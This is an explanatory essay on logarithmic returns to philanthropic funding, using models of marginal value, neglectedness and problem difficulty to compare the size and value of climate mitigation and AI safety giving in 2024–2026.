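# Logarithmic returns to funding and the gap between climate and AI safety philanthropy

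## The question and the ideas it needs

Climate change mitigation is the effort to limit global warming, chiefly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Governments, companies and philanthropists (foundations and private donors) fund both. Philanthropists give climate mitigation many billions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts that total at more than ten times what they give AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a major funder of AI safety and published the comparison to attract other donors.

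Suppose a donor with no prior commitment to either field wants to know where the next dollar would do more good. The gap alone isn't enough to tell, because AI safety might get little money either because donors overlook it or because money can do little there. The donor also needs some account of how the good a field does depends on its funding. On one simple account, each doubling of a field's funding buys about the same amount of progress, so a dollar does more good in the field with less funding, roughly in proportion to the gap.

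### Marginal and average value

The average value of a field's money is the total good the field achieves divided by the total it spends. The marginal value is the good one more dollar would do at the field's current funding level. A donor should look at marginal value, because a new donation doesn't change what the existing money achieves.

Average and marginal returns can rank two fields differently. Suppose donors have funded three projects in field A at $1 million each, which saved 100, 40 and 10 lives, and the best unfunded project would save 5 for the same amount. In field B, they have funded one $1 million project, which saved 30 lives, and the best unfunded project would save 20. Past funding saved an average of 50 lives per million dollars in A and 30 in B, but the next million would save 5 lives in A and 20 in B.

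Something like this has happened in global health. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that in the 2000s a donor could have saved a life for roughly $300 in today's money by getting more children in sub-Saharan Africa vaccinated. Gavi (the international vaccine alliance) and similar organisations then took up most of those opportunities. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved, so a donor who relied on the old figure would expect to save ten times too many lives.

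Research gives a further reason to be wary of averages. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, points out that the average value of research would be the right figure only if work left undone now could never be done later. Usually somebody does it later, so an extra grant gives the field a head start. The grant's value is the extra progress the field has made at each future date because of it.

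Most donors can treat a field's marginal value as fixed when they give, but a donor large enough to change it has to keep checking it. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy tried to do this in its global health work, which is separate from its AI safety giving. It moved money towards whichever area had the higher marginal value until the values were equal. In her example, a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States funds malaria treatment first, starting with the most cost-effective projects. The grantmaker turns to cancer only when another dollar for malaria would save no more children than a dollar for cancer. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is big enough to reach that point.

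### Returns curves

A returns curve plots the good a field achieves against its annual spending. The curve's slope at the field's current funding is the marginal value. Nobody can normally observe the true curve, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) stresses, so every formula for it is a model chosen because it fits the little evidence available and is easy to work with.

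Most models have diminishing returns, so the curve keeps rising but gets flatter. The usual reason is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to the regions with the most malaria and the least medicine. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions where each treatment saves fewer lives. Diminishing returns are what to expect on average. The Centre for Effective Altruism thinks true returns often rise over some stretch of funding, even though expected returns generally fall.

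Measuring spending per year is a simplification. Bed nets against malaria last about two years, so the relevant spending is the total over that period. A malaria vaccine only has to be developed once, so 80,000 Hours notes that the relevant spending is everything anyone has ever spent on the research. Climate mitigation and AI safety each include some work of both types.

### Logarithmic and isoelastic returns

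Write R for a field's annual funding and V for the good it achieves. Returns are logarithmic when

V = a ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a positive number that differs from field to field. (One can add a constant to V without changing anything below.) Two lines then give the properties that matter:

Marginal value: dV/dR = a/R

Value of a doubling: a ln(2R) − a ln R = a ln 2 ≈ 0.69a

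With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does half as much good once funding has doubled, but each doubling adds the same amount of good whether the field started from a million dollars or a billion. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two problems, one receiving $1 billion a year and the other $10 billion. Doubling the funding solves the same share of either problem, say 10%, but costs $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second. If the problems are equally large, a dollar does ten times as much good in the field with less funding.

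The formula can't hold when funding is close to zero. As R approaches zero, ln R falls without limit, which would make the first dollar in an empty field infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt claims logarithmic returns only "over a reasonable range" of funding, and expects them to break down at the start of a field and near its end.

Logarithmic returns belong to a larger family that economists call isoelastic, in which

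Marginal value = k / R^η

with k a constant. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) is the curvature. In plain words, a 1% rise in funding lowers the value of the next dollar by about η per cent, and it does so at every size of field. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1.

| Curvature η | Value of the next dollar after funding doubles | Good added by each doubling, compared with the doubling before |
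|---|---|---|
| 0 (no decline) | unchanged | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | falls to 71% | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 (logarithmic) | falls to 50% | the same |
| 2 | falls to 25% | half as much |

Curvature depends on how many slightly worse projects remain after the best ones are funded. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the exact relationship. Suppose donors fund a field's projects from best to worst, and the total money the field can spend on projects with cost-effectiveness of at least x is proportional to 1/x^α, for some fixed α. If donors have spent R and the next project has cost-effectiveness x, then R is proportional to 1/x^α, so x is proportional to 1/R^(1/α). Since x is the marginal value of funding, η = 1/α. When α is 1, halving the minimum cost-effectiveness donors accept doubles the money the field can use, and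 returns are logarithmic. When α is 2, halving it quadruples the money, and η is only 0.5.

Funders have used different values of η. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model giving through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and elsewhere tends to assume logarithmic returns by default. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, once said his intuition was that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. The Centre for Effective Altruism turns that remark into a curve with η of about 0.7, though Karnofsky had only a limited range of funding in mind.

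### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who compare causes rarely draw curves. Many of them use a framework with three factors, which Open Philanthropy devised for choosing causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a quantitative version, developed with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. It defines the factors so that they multiply into the quantity a donor wants:

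good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability, or solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar brings about. It equals 1 divided by current funding, up to a factor of 100.

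The percentages cancel, so the product is true by definition. The substantive claim is the added assumption that tractability stays the same as a field grows. This holds under logarithmic returns, because a doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem at any starting level, and the size of the field affects the answer only through neglectedness. If returns are not logarithmic, tractability changes with funding, and a comparison based on neglectedness alone will go wrong. 80,000 Hours once scored tractability by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced the switch to asking what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.

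80,000 Hours built its scoring system on this assumption, with two points standing for a factor of ten. A problem with $100 million a year of direct spending scores 6 for neglectedness and one with $10 billion scores 2, so the smaller field starts with a hundredfold advantage before anyone considers what the money buys. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, and regards a difference of three or fewer as a close call. For neglectedness, it counts only direct effort, the work of people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. If other people make progress as a by-product of something else, the tractability score is supposed to be lower to allow for it. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness more weight than it has justified.

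Open Philanthropy has used the same factors more loosely. Oehlsen calls them proxies for cost-effectiveness, useful when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that over the past decade the organisation has come to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to judge in advance. It still thinks the first dollars in a truly neglected field can be especially effective, but it will also fund work in a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

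### The argument in premises

With these terms the case for sending the next dollar to AI safety can be set out in six premises.

1. A donor should give where the next dollar does the most good.
2. Philanthropists give climate mitigation many times what they give AI safety. The multiple is the funding ratio.
3. A doubling of AI safety funding is worth about as much as a doubling of climate funding, or at least the shortfall is smaller than the funding ratio.
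4. AI safety is not stuck below a threshold, a level of funding under which extra money achieves little and over which it achieves much.
5. AI safety has the absorptive capacity for more money: it has enough people, organisations and grantmakers to spend more this year without a sharp fall in the value of the work.
6. Returns in both fields are roughly logarithmic.

Therefore the next dollar does more good in AI safety. The size of the advantage comes from dividing one marginal value, a/R, by the other:

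advantage of AI safety = (value of a doubling in AI safety ÷ value of a doubling in climate) × funding ratio

If doubling the funding of either field is worth the same and climate receives ten times as much money, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in AI safety. It does more good in climate only if doubling climate funding is worth more than ten times as much as doubling AI safety funding. People will value these doublings differently if they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much future generations count, and funding data can't settle that disagreement. They can still compare their own estimates with the break-even point to see which field comes out ahead.

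Four objections each challenge a different premise. The gap itself may be evidence against premise 3, since other donors may have looked at AI safety and concluded that doubling its funding would achieve very little. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons, though it thinks bad reasons are common. A critic of premise 4 can say that a small field must reach a certain size before money achieves much, and 80,000 Hours allows that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

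The objection to premise 5 comes from inside the field, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams. According to the post, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but most of that money is held up because so few advisers can find and vet projects.

Premise 6 fails if the two returns curves have different shapes. Climate might have a long supply of projects nearly as good as the ones donors already fund, in which case its next dollar has lost little value despite the funding it already receives. Alternatively, returns to AI safety funding might barely diminish. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, cites a 2016 argument by Michael Dickens that work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, shows no detectable diminishing returns.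 If that held for AI safety, its curvature would be near zero, and a small budget would not raise the value of its next dollar.

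## How large the funding gap is

Climate philanthropy is several times larger than AI safety philanthropy on any count, so premise 2 holds. How many times larger is much less certain. It depends on which donors and which work one includes, and on the year, because AI safety giving is growing so fast.

### Climate giving

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). That was about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving worldwide. ClimateWorks, a foundation that helps other climate funders plan their giving, has published such estimates since 2020. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026), written by ClimateWorks staff, puts the foundations' part at $6 billion, 30% more than the year before. That leaves between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion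 from individuals.

*Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) estimates that philanthropic giving to climate mitigation in 2023 was between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion, including $4.8 billion from foundations. The range is wide because individual giving is hard to estimate. Two research firms put it at roughly $10.5 billion, excluding the largest gifts, which they thought might add $215 million to $1.9 billion. After its own checks, ClimateWorks settled on $5 billion to $11 billion for all individual giving, including large gifts. The firms' estimate is near the top of that range, so ClimateWorks apparently thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

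The figure for foundations is more reliable. More than 90 leading climate foundations contribute data, and ClimateWorks fills in the rest from tax filings, websites and partner organisations. Where ClimateWorks knows the payment dates, it counts money in the year a foundation pays it, so a $50 million gift paid over ten years counts as $5 million a year.

ClimateWorks defines mitigation broadly. Its count includes clean electricity, transport, forests, farming and carbon removal, as well as campaigning, lawsuits, diplomacy and efforts to change how banks and investors treat fossil fuels. It excludes adaptation, or work to cope with the warming that does happen, which received at least $600 million from foundations in 2023. The boundary isn't sharp; for example, in a Packard Foundation conversation, the heads of Packard and ClimateWorks describe electric vehicles in Ethiopia and tropical forest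 protection as both climate and development work. But adding the known adaptation money would raise the total by only about 5%, so the definition matters less here than the uncertainty about individual donors.

### AI safety giving

AI safety funding has no count of similar age or quality. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

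Coefficient's own giving has risen steeply since then. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave these figures for its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations):

- 2024: $168 million
- 2025: $351 million
- 2026: on track for more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone

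The 2026 figure is easy to confuse with the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). That total covered all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

The best source for the rest of the field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a public platform for funding AI safety projects. It lists funders with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. The rows in the 1 November 2026 edition sum to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Manifund also expects $200 million from Longview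 Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $100 million each from the foundations Macroscopic and Astralis.

Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows, because some funders give to others that make grants of their own. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient's budget, is also funding $29 million of this year's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Double counting is a small problem, though. Removing that $29 million and the entire rows for BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new fund that pools several donors' money) would lower the 2026 total by $93 million, or about 5%.

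Guesswork in the estimates is a bigger problem. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Over the same months, Manifund added Astralis and roughly doubled its figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. The total hardly changed only because these corrections happened to cancel out.

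Some rows also include work outside a strict definition of AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million is its planned giving across all its interests, which include animal welfare and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is for a programme that covers biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. That figure is extrapolated from $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising, and by November it hadn't published a list of them. Without the foundation's row, the 2026 total would be $1.6 billion.

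The same list provides a check on Coefficient's twentyfold estimate. For 2024, Manifund lists $41 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million to $6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, which suggests roughly $30 million for 2024. With Coefficient's $168 million, the total is about $250 million. The other funders on the list would have had to give at least $200 million more for the total to reach the bottom of the range that Coefficient's estimate implies, and they gave only about $60 million in 2025. Coefficient probably counted a wider range of work, such as AI policy. On the narrower count, climate giving in 2024 was about 50 to 75 times AI safety giving.

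Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) uses a stricter definition and estimates $0.22 billion for 2025, well under half of Manifund's total. This estimate is the starting point of a scenario model about future donors, so it deserves less weight than a list of grants, but it shows how much the total can fall when an analyst leaves out neighbouring work.

Manifund also keeps Trace, a database of individual grants. It listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from all years when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund cautions that AI sorted most of the grants by cause, and that Manifund guesses the totals of funders who don't report. Climate philanthropists gave at least three times the $3.5 billion in 2024 alone, so the gap is large even if Trace's total is far off.

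### The funding ratios

Every ratio in this table is arithmetic, a climate figure from ClimateWorks divided by an AI safety figure from Manifund or Chuzeville.

| Funding ratio (arithmetic) | AI safety in 2025: $0.57 billion | AI safety in 2026, expected: $1.85 billion | AI safety in 2025, strict definition: $0.22 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate giving in 2024: $11.7–18.4 billion | 21–32 | 6–10 | 53–84 |
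| Climate foundations only in 2024: $6 billion | 11 | 3 | 27 |

The ratios run from about 3 to a little over 80. The low end compares climate foundations alone with every AI safety funder on Manifund's list. This understates the gap, because much of the AI safety money comes from a few rich individuals, and the foundation figure leaves out similar climate donors. The top row slightly overstates the gap, because it includes small gifts from households, which Manifund's list mostly misses. Still, the top row is the closer match, and on Manifund's definition it gives a ratio of 20 to 30 for 2025 and 6 to 10 for 2026.

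The table's 2025 and 2026 ratios use climate giving from 2024. ClimateWorks has no total yet for 2025, only early signs that giving held steady or grew. The midpoint of its estimated range for climate giving rose by 20% between 2023 and 2024. If giving kept growing at that rate, the 2025 ratios would be 1.2 times as large as in the table and the 2026 ratios 1.44 times as large, which would raise a 2026 ratio of 6–10 to 9–14.

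The climate and AI safety figures also count grants at different times. ClimateWorks counts payments where it can, while Coefficient's $1 billion consists of commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient has recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Because the field is growing so fast, payments lag behind commitments. If Coefficient paid every grant in two equal yearly instalments, its 2026 payments would be half of that year's $1 billion plus half of 2025's $409 million, or about $0.7 billion. The AI safety total would then drop to about $1.56 billion, and the ratio of climate to AI safety funding would rise to between 8 and 12. Comparing different years and counting grants differently both make the gap in the 2026 column look smaller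 than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

Even so, the ratio of climate to AI safety giving is falling. Manifund expects AI safety giving to more than triple in a year, and climate giving can't plausibly grow that fast. AP's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (November 2026) reports that the seven founders of Anthropic, an AI company, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut. If 1% of that reached AI safety in a single year, it would add more than half of the 2026 total. But the founders may prefer other causes, and many Anthropic employees who also hope to give can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In Chuzeville's base scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for AI safety in 2028. Climate giving at its 2024 level would be only about two or three times that amount,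 though the AI safety field may not be able to spend that much well.

### Which money belongs in the formula

The comparison so far covers only philanthropy, but most of the money for climate mitigation isn't philanthropic. Menon and Dooley put worldwide investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025, roughly 150 times climate philanthropy. A donor has to decide whether to count that money in R, the funding that the logarithmic formula divides by.

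Write P for a field's philanthropic money and G for what governments and companies spend on it. If all of it does the same work, so that a philanthropist's dollar buys just what a government's next dollar would have bought, then

V = a ln(P + G), and marginal value = a/(P + G)

If philanthropy does work that nobody else will pay for, G drops out:

V = a ln P, and marginal value = a/P

If P is $15 billion for climate, near the middle of ClimateWorks' range, and G is $2,200 billion, the next climate dollar is worth a/2,215 under the first assumption and a/15 under the second. For the same a, the second value is nearly 150 times the first.

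For AI safety, P was about $0.57 billion in 2025, and nobody has a good figure for G. G would include safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and gifts in kind, such as the computing power "valued at $250 million" that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised to British AI safety and security research over five years. If G were $5 billion a year, total climate money would be about 400 times total AI safety money. For that ratio to fall to about 26, the ratio for philanthropy alone, G would have to exceed $80 billion. It could be that large only if it included much of AI companies' ordinary engineering, on the grounds that engineers are always trying to make their systems do what they intend.

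It would be a mistake to conclude that switching to total spending makes the case for AI safety 15 times stronger. The constant a changes as well. In the first formula it reflects the value of doubling everything the world spends on the problem, which for climate means finding another $2.2 trillion a year. In the second it reflects the value of doubling philanthropy, which takes another $15 billion. If the two kinds of money really do the same work, doubling climate philanthropy alone adds

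a ln(2,230/2,215) ≈ 0.007a

whereas doubling all climate money adds 0.69a, about a hundred times as much. A donor who pictures what a doubling of the world's whole climate effort would achieve, and then divides by philanthropy's $15 billion, makes the next climate dollar look nearly 150 times better than it is. The same slip is possible with AI safety, but it matters less there if G is small.

The case for using total spending is that opportunities aren't reserved for one type of funder. Governments and companies also take the best projects first, and philanthropists can no longer fund the ones they take. Almost any problem looks neglected if one counts only a small enough part of its funding. And if a cheap, obvious project has gone without government money for years, there may be a reason outsiders can't see. AI safety has at least one clear case of different types of funders supporting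 the same work. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute, pools contributions from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The case for counting philanthropy alone is that a foundation can do things a government or a company can't, such as criticise a ministry, lobby for a law or pay for a trial that no investor would fund. In the Packard Foundation conversation, Mountford, the head of ClimateWorks, gives the example of a philanthropic initiative in India that helped the company EESL pool orders for ceiling fans that use half the usual electricity. Costs fell by up to 30% and the fans' market share tripled. ClimateWorks has an interest in telling such stories, since it wants donors to give more to climate, but it is plausible that a small grant changed what a much larger amount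 of other people's money bought. Coefficient Giving makes a related point about AI policy, where the source of a group's money affects who will listen to it. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors and a European group from European ones, so a dollar from one funder can't simply replace a dollar from another.

Stories like the one about the fans also suggest that G sometimes raises the value of philanthropy. A grant that improves how a government spends its climate budget is worth more when the budget is bigger. In that case, the value of a in the second formula grows with G, and the trillions going into clean energy count in favour of climate philanthropy.

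Most fields are probably somewhere in between. If only a share s of the other money does the same work as philanthropy, the next dollar is worth a/(P + sG). For climate, if s is just 1%, the denominator rises from $15 billion to $37 billion and the value of the next dollar falls by about 60%. So when G is this large, it matters even to a donor who thinks philanthropy nearly always does work that other money doesn't. But $2.2 trillion surely overstates the G that matters. Much of it comes from investors who build solar farms because they expect a profit, and 80,000 Hours wouldn't count that as direct effort.

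The ratios in the table are the right ones for a donor who thinks philanthropy has its effect mostly through the work it funds directly. That donor has to compare what the world would gain from doubling climate philanthropy, from $15 billion a year to $30 billion, with what it would gain from doubling AI safety philanthropy, from $0.57 billion to $1.14 billion.

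## The case that each doubling buys similar progress

A 20- or 30-fold funding gap makes an extra dollar that much more valuable in AI safety only if a doubling of funding buys about as much progress in a large field as in a small one. There is little direct evidence on how returns change with funding in either field. People who assume logarithmic returns mostly defend the assumption with simple models of how money turns into progress, which they check against the history of science and technology.

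### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt begins with problems such as fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Nobody can say what it would cost to develop an economical fusion reactor, even to the nearest factor of ten. By contrast, a planner can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, because that job repeats one known task many times.

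He models such a problem as having a fixed difficulty D, measured in money. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. The returns curve would be a single step for a funder who knew D, but a funder who doesn't can only plot the chance that a given total is enough, and that curve is smooth.

Suppose the funder knows only that D is somewhere between $10 million and $100 billion. The range covers four factors of ten, and a funder with no reason to favour any of them gives each a 25% chance of containing D. (Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution, because it is flat on a logarithmic scale.) The range covers about 13.3 doublings, since 2 to the power of 13.3 is about 10,000. Each doubling is equally likely to contain D, so each adds 100 ÷ 13.3, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success.

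| Total spent so far | Cost of doubling it | Chance that the doubling solves the problem, judged before any work starts | The same chance, once the money so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 7.5% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 7.5% | 15% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 7.5% | 30% |

Judged at the outset, the doubling from $10 billion adds the same 7.5 points as the doubling from $10 million and costs a thousand times as much. In general, if D lies between x and y and solving the problem is worth W, the expected good from spending a total of z is

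V = W × ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Apart from a constant, this is the logarithmic formula V = a ln R, with z in place of R and a = W/ln(y/x).

Donors, however, choose among problems that nobody has solved yet, so the last column is closer to their position. If funders have spent $1 billion without solving a problem, D must lie in the remaining two factors of ten, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of solving it. If they have spent $100 million on one unsolved problem and $10 billion on another of equal value, an extra dollar is 33 times as likely to solve the first, where purely logarithmic returns would make it 100 times as likely. The ratio is smaller because the $10 billion problem is nearer the top of its range, which makes its next doubling more likely to succeed.

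That correction depends on the $100 billion ceiling. Cotton-Barratt also tries a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling and suits someone with no idea of a problem's scale. If spending z dollars has failed to solve a problem, the chance that one more dollar succeeds is α/z, where α sets how quickly the probability falls at very high difficulties. If α is the same for both problems, the less crowded one keeps its full hundredfold advantage. But a Pareto distribution also has faults, since it treats every problem as soluble and always leaves a real chance of success in the next minute, even for fusion.

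Cotton-Barratt thinks a careful person's beliefs would form a smooth hump, with middling difficulties the most likely, and doesn't think anyone's are exactly log-uniform. He argues that the hump has to be broad if the person can't name any factor-of-ten range with more than about a 30% chance of containing D. In his example, a flat line stays within roughly a factor of two of the central part of the hump.

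The approximation gets worse when the funder knows something about the costs. If the problem includes routine work that will certainly cost 1,000 units, the first 999 units can't solve it. If a slow but reliable method costs 100,000 units and a quicker one might exist, returns are roughly logarithmic until spending nears 100,000, where the chance of success jumps.

The ignorance about D that makes the curve logarithmic also makes the gain from each doubling small. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the gain from extra work is inversely proportional to the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. If D could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, each doubling would add only 5 points. The post warns against replacing the range with a best guess. Suppose the world is going to spend $1 billion on a problem and a donor's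 best guess for D is $1.5 billion. Another $1 billion then looks certain to succeed, although it adds only 7.5 points under the four-factor range. The post raises the concern that people overestimate their chance of making the difference in this way, particularly on hard problems in AI. A donor comparing causes who made this mistake would overestimate the value of a doubling in AI safety, which premise 3 depends on.

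The funding ratios also don't match this model, because z is all the money anyone has ever spent on the problem, while the ratios compare giving in a single year. Annual and cumulative ratios would be the same if both fields grew at the same steady rate, but AI safety giving has grown much faster, so a larger share of its total is recent. Climate giving in 2023 and 2024 alone was $21 billion to $34 billion, six to ten times the $3.5 billion that Manifund's database lists for AI safety in all years. Including earlier climate giving would raise that multiple. A donor who takes the model literally should therefore use a larger ratio than the 6–10 for 2026.

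### Many problems in one field

Every tonne of emissions that a project avoids reduces warming a little, so climate mitigation doesn't fit an all-or-nothing model. Cotton-Barratt has a second model for fields that contain many separate problems. He mainly has research fields in mind, but he includes lobbying for a range of related policies, which covers a good deal of climate philanthropy. He proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for such fields. He regards it as a law only in the sense that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip) is one, in that both are decent first approximations.

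The law needs some assumptions about the problems:

- Their difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems aren't systematically more or less beneficial than easy ones.
- Benefits vary less than difficulties, and no single benefit dwarfs the others.

Suppose the problems in a field have difficulties of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where difficulty is the cost of solving the problem, and each solution is worth one unit of good. Researchers solve the easiest problems first. The first problem costs 1, the first two cost 3 in total, the first three cost 7 and the first four cost 15. The first ten cost 1,023, and the eleventh costs another 1,024. Each doubling of total spending therefore buys about one more solution. If there were ten problems at each level of difficulty, each doubling would buy about ten. The benefits can also vary, as long as their average is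 about the same at each level.

In the single-problem model, the funder's expected progress grows logarithmically with funding, but the actual result is one sudden success. With many problems, researchers solve one after another, so actual progress follows the logarithmic curve too.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a problem four times as difficult is worth twice as much, each doubling of spending buys 1.4 times as much good as the one before, and η is 0.5. If it is worth only half as much, η is 1.5. In general, if benefit is proportional to difficulty to the power of c, and c is at most 1, then η = 1 − c. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits, which would push η above 1.

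The result also depends on costs varying more than benefits. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about how much extra thinking improves a plan, considers lines of inquiry that take equal effort but differ widely in promise. If they are worth 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their total value never reaches 2, however many researchers pursue. Cost-effectiveness falls in the same sequence in Cotton-Barratt's field, but his field can spend twice as much money at each step down, while this one can spend only the same amount. The post acknowledges that a model of this kind "to a large extent" assumes its conclusion, since it assumes the range of promise from the start. The same criticism applies to a model that starts with a wide range of difficulties.

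Researchers don't always know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt compares three ways of choosing what to work on:

- With full knowledge, researchers take the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost first.
- If they know the difficulties but not the benefits, they take the easiest first.
- If they know neither, they work on every problem in parallel, with equal resources for each.

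Real fields are somewhere between full knowledge and none. He argues that the first two methods both give roughly logarithmic returns over a central range, although the range may differ. The third also solves problems in order of difficulty, but it spreads money over problems that researchers won't solve until later. He used a spreadsheet to test how much this matters in some examples. The first problem has difficulty 1, each later problem is 1.05 times as difficult as the one before, and all have equal benefits. The table gives his results for parallel work. The easiest-first column and the values of η are calculated from his set-up.

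| Problems in the field | Rise in total spending | Fall in marginal value if returns are logarithmic | Fall if researchers take the easiest first | Fall if they work in parallel | Implied η for parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 to 1,000 | 5 times | 4.6 times | about 4 times | about 0.85 |
| 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | 2.0 times | about 1.4 times | about 0.5 |
| 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | 2.0 times | 1.9 times | about 0.9 |

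Parallel work makes returns fall more slowly than logarithmically, because researchers concentrate their effort on the fewer problems that remain. The effect is large only in the second row, where they have solved 81 of the field's 100 problems by the time spending reaches 2,000. Cotton-Barratt doubts that most fields behave like this, since more work usually raises new questions. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematics project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

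### Ranking opportunities by cost-effectiveness

A grantmaker usually compares grants, and one problem may need many of them. The model in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* therefore starts from a ranking of everything a field could fund. An earlier form of the result was η = 1/α, where α describes how much more money a field can use as donors lower their standards. The post itself works with a density S(q), the amount of money the field can spend per unit of cost-effectiveness around the level q. It assumes a power law:

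S(q) = k q^p, with p below −1

Here p is −α − 1, so η = 1/α becomes

η = 1 / (−p − 1)

Returns are logarithmic only when p is −2, meaning that density falls with the square of cost-effectiveness.

Suppose a field can spend $10 million on projects that save at least 100 lives per million dollars. If p is −2, it can spend $20 million on projects that save at least 50 lives per million, and $40 million on projects that save at least 25. The projects that save between 50 and 100 lives per million cost $10 million in total and save about 690 lives. Those that save between 25 and 50 are half as cost-effective, but they can absorb $20 million, so they also save about 690. Each doubling of the budget funds the next such group of projects and saves about 690 more lives.

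The model doesn't require an exponent of −2. An exponent of −1.5 gives an η of 2, and Open Philanthropy's η of 0.375 for GiveWell corresponds to an exponent of about −3.7. The post defends the general shape more than any particular exponent, arguing that extremely good opportunities are rare, that there are endless ways to spend money inefficiently, and that many real-world quantities follow power laws. It also notes that a power law makes the mathematics easy.

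Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that he had instead assumed a log-uniform distribution, which is roughly flat on a logarithmic scale. He thought a power law might be right where there are very many slightly effective ways to spend money. He still preferred the log-uniform model for the difficulty of important research breakthroughs. But he wondered whether funding research might be closer to the power-law case, because a funder could find any amount of mediocre research to support, especially after advertising the money.

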